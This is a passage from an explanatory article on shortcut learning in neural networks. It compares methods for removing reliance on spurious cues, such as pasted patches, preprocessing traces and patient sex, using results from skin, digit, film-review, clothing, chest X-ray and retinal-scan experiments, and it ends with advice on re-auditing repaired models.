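- On skin images with coloured patches pasted in, the second version was the only method to raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Retraining on the clean images made almost no difference, so a network doesn't forget a cue just because the cue is absent from a small new dataset.
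- On digits, the second version kept accuracy high when the hidden cue was a blur or a colour shift instead of a mark. This is encouraging for traces without a location.
- On mountain bikes with a grey frame, the cue most like padding, no method improved on the original network. The frame had only a small effect to begin with, and the repairs cost some ordinary accuracy.
- On film reviews, the researchers had added a fixed sentence to 25% of the positive training reviews. With this sentence at the end of every test review, the original model was right 50% of the time and the repaired one 88.8%. On ordinary reviews, the repair lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.1%.

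The method can also suppress useful evidence that is rare in the approved images. After it was applied to a network that detects blond hair, the network found more blond people among men and people wearing neckties, but fewer among people in hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is harder to see.

Approved images that go through the usual preprocessing pipeline contain the artifact, so the rule preserves the neurons that respond to it. To suppress a model's reliance on padded bars, for example, the developer would have to use approved images without bars, such as photographs that were originally square.

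### Do better-looking maps mean better behaviour?

Explanation-guided learning trains a network with information about which evidence it should use, usually an outline of the object. For example, developers rewarded the brain-scan network for placing relevance inside the brain. Such training can clearly change the relevance maps. Dembinsky and colleagues asked whether it also changes what the network relies on.

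In one experiment, networks were trained to name garments in pictures of clothing pasted onto small photographs. The images contained a shortcut, which was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but was unrelated to it in the main test set.

The researchers compared two approaches. One either penalises relevance outside the garment in the attribution map or rewards a map that matches the garment's outline. The other changes the images, and its most successful form also trains the network on copies in which a plain average background replaces everything except the garment.

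| What the training changes | Largest average gain in accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution map | 1.6 percentage points | Up to 14 points more relevance on the garment |
| The images | 4.8 percentage points | More reliance on the garment when the shortcut is easy to separate from it |

Training on the maps thus improved the maps far more than the network's behaviour. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the study's main text describes choosing the strength of each method by accuracy on that same test set.

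Removing the background worked best for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the garment. It would probably also help less with compression and resizing traces, since these would remain on the object.

The researchers also altered pixels in order of their relevance, to test whether the maps identified the pixels that affected the predictions. In one case with the coloured square, combining all the training methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment and moved relevance onto it. Yet the maps became worse at identifying the influential pixels. The researchers interpreted this to mean that training had shifted the maps towards the garment more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. A team that used maps to train a model therefore needs other evidence, such as an intervention test, to show that the repair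 worked.

### Separating a trace from the diagnosis

Feature disentanglement is meant to keep a known trace out of the features that predict the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several such methods. Most of the networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the diagnosis and two for predicting the trace. Training penalised any statistical dependence between the two pairs.

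One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail as the shortcut. This second task is closer to a preprocessing artifact. The shortcut agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The researchers tested the networks on a balanced set of images, in which the shortcut and the diagnosis were unrelated, and on an inverted set, in which they disagreed 95% of the time.

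The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rare training images until all combinations of diagnosis and shortcut are equally common. The table also includes two disentanglement methods. Distance correlation uses a formula to measure the dependence between the pairs, and MINE trains an extra network to estimate it.

| Method | X-rays, balanced (AUC) | X-rays, inverted (AUC) | Eye scans, balanced (AUC) | Eye scans, inverted (AUC) | Filter predicted from the diagnosis features (chance 50%) | Training time, eye scans |
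|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 84% | 5 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 80% | 6 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 77% | 11 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 55% | 10 min |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 53% | 76 min |

On the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation gained another 0.01, which is well within the variation between runs. On the eye scans, distance correlation helped more and removed most of the information about the filter from the diagnosis features. MINE gave similar results but took over seven times as long to train.

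None of this was visible on the original eye-scan test set, which contained no filtered images. Every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 there, including the network with no remedy. The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was. For the eye scans, results clearly improved only when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis in about 90% or more of the relevant training images.

To use these methods, the team has to know which images have the trace, which is easy if the pipeline records its settings. Rebalancing also requires exceptions to the correlation. If the correlation holds in 95% of images, each exception must be used about 19 times as often as an ordinary image. If there are no exceptions, the team has to create some by changing or randomising the preprocessing step.

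### Repeating the audit

Models may have several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when one stops working, as DeGrave and colleagues noted in work on COVID-19 X-rays cited by Müller and Berens. For example, a network that can no longer use padded bars might start using the texture left by resizing. The team should therefore repeat all its controls, including those that showed no problem the first time.

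The revised model should score about the same whether the old preprocessing trace agrees with the label, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. Developers can build a test set for each case by running the same images through different pipeline settings. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful repair may lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because the model had been using the shortcut to get some answers right. A team that keeps the model with the highest score on that set could therefore reject the repair.

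The comparison should cover several training runs of the old and new versions. If the team used its test images to find the defect or tune the repair, it needs new images for the final measurement.
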